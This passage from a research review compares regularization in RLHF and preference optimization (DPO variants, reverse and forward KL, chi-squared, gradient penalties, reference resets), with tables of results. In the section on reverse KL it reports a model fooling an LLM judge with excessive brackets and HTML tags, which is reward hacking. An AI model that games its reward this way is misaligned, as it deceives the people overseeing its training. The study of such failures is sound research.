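| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
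| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO | Pairwise | – | – | 31.6% |
| f-DPO, forward KL | Pairwise | – | – | 28.4% |

On summarization, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of each other, and the standard error of each win rate is about 1.3 points. On ArenaHard and mathematics, each of the four original pairwise methods beats every pointwise method. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the p-value for this complete separation is 1/70, or 0.014. The ranking within the pairwise group varies by task, and the ArenaHard intervals of about ±2 points overlap. Using a reference policy in the loss gave no consistent advantage.

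Tuning mattered more than the choice among tuned methods. ASFT and ORPO originally had no β, and adding and tuning one raised their TL;DR win rates by 43.4 and 7.0 points, respectively. The win rates of the eight tuned methods differ by at most 5.4 points.

The study also tests supervised likelihood terms. After supervised training on UltraFeedback, ORPO's pairwise loss alone reached a length-adjusted win rate of 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, close to DPO's 23.4%. Keeping ORPO's likelihood term lowered the win rate to 13.4%. The preferred responses in UltraFeedback come from other models, unlike those in Iterative RPO.

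Forward KL did clearly worse than reverse KL. With f-DPO, it averaged 26.7% on mathematics with Qwen 7B and 28.4% with Qwen 14B, compared with 30.2% and 32.8% for DPO. Both searches covered the same six values of β, but the DPO search covered four learning rates, while the forward KL search covered only two at 7B and one at 14B. The two rates tried at 7B included DPO's best. A fuller search might narrow these gaps, though they are large compared with the differences among the other pairwise methods.

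AlphaPO, which uses an adjustable link, had beaten SimPO and DPO on chat benchmarks. Here it performed about as well as SimPO and worse than DPO at 14B. Its advantage does not carry over to mathematics, though this does not refute the earlier result because the tasks differ.

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the ranking objective matters more than how a loss scores each response. Their evidence comes from fixed datasets of preference pairs and does not include the chi-squared divergence, which has the strongest theoretical guarantees.

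### Reverse KL against no penalty

Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because a developer can switch the penalty off. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward: a reward model, a language model acting as judge and a rule-based check. They compared a reverse KL penalty with no penalty and with their own method, which maximizes

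J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward. The second term favors flat maxima, where small changes in the model's parameters hardly change the reward. They argue that overrated responses often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy.

The AlpacaFarm rows give win rates against reference answers on general instructions, and the GSM8K rows give true accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and reward | Model size | Start | No penalty | Reverse KL | Gradient penalty |
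|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty and stopped every run early according to its training win rate. Reverse KL still beat no penalty by 4 to 9 points, so unlike in the 2022 result, it did more than early stopping alone. The worst failure came from training with the judge and no penalty, when the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The smaller model, trained with the same judge, learned to fool the judge by adding excessive brackets and new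 HTML tags.

With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty did not help. The smallest model's eight-point drop probably overstates the harm, because a very small β would have brought its score close to the result without a penalty.

The gradient penalty had the highest score in every row. The researchers who proposed it also ran the comparison, and they tested only small models, so the method needs an independent test. It is also a different kind of remedy because it does not measure distance from a reference policy.

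In another experiment, changing the reference policy helped more than changing β. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one while training against a learned reward, and used an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the true reward. If each stage reaches its exact optimum, i stages at coefficient β give the same policy as one stage at β/i. In actual training, however, the resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B on TL;DR from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched them. They also helped Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 0.5B, but not Qwen 1.5B.

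The gold score improved in these runs, even though a moving reference policy can follow the trained policy toward reward errors. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter maxima. Their measurements support this explanation, since within each stage the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses once the reward had leveled off. The resets also required many more gradient steps, so the training budgets were not equal.

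### Forward KL toward other policies

Two further comparisons of KL directions reached opposite results because their penalties kept the policy close to different distributions.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses two penalties, one for diverging from the reference policy and one for diverging from the policy that generated the current batch. Using forward KL for the second penalty gave steadier learning curves but consistently lower final performance than reverse KL. The paper's explanation is that reverse KL lets the policy move more aggressively toward high-reward responses. That could also be a drawback when the reward is imperfect.

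In their work on Lp-Reg, Huang and colleagues found that forward KL worked much better than reverse KL as the penalty toward a filtered copy of the policy. They regard this copy as a rough guide, so forcing the policy to match it strictly does harm. Forward KL only discourages the policy from dropping tokens that remain likely in the copy. Reverse KL is also a poor fit because it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a token that the filter removed.

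Neither experiment shows which direction works better toward a fixed reference policy.

### Published training recipes

Ackermann and colleagues report that the 2025 recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open-weight models, left out the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. Kimi's developers kept it for stability. These recipes differ in whether they use a KL penalty at all, and they are not evidence about chi-squared or forward KL.

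Leaving out the penalty for rule-based rewards is consistent with the GSM8K results, since an exact check gives the policy fewer errors to exploit. Extending the practice to learned rewards would be a mistake, because removing the penalty lowered the true score for every model size in the experiments with a reward model or a judge.

### Why theory and measurement can disagree

The best argument for chi-squared is the two-prompt construction in the analysis of χPO, which shows that tuning β cannot always make reverse KL work well. The theory predicts that chi-squared will outperform a well-tuned reverse KL penalty when data are plentiful for ordinary responses but missing for some that the reward model overrates.

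Standard benchmarks could easily miss such a gap. Suppose the failure affects 1% of prompts, and chi-squared raises the win rate on those prompts from 0% to 50%. The overall win rate then rises by only half a percentage point. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 80,000 test prompts per method, while the TL;DR tests described above used about 500. An average win rate can also hide how serious the rare failures are.

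Defenders of reverse KL can reply that the construction is a worst case. In practice, developers can raise β, stop early, collect labels on the tuned policy's own responses, or retrain the reward model. The chi-squared penalty also has practical drawbacks, and the χPO experiments mostly used a milder link function with weaker guarantees. At well-chosen settings, the measured advantage over reverse KL has been within the noise.

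Researchers could distinguish between these positions by leaving some kinds of response out of the reward model's training data, tuning both penalties with the same budget, and reporting true reward separately for the prompts where those responses matter.
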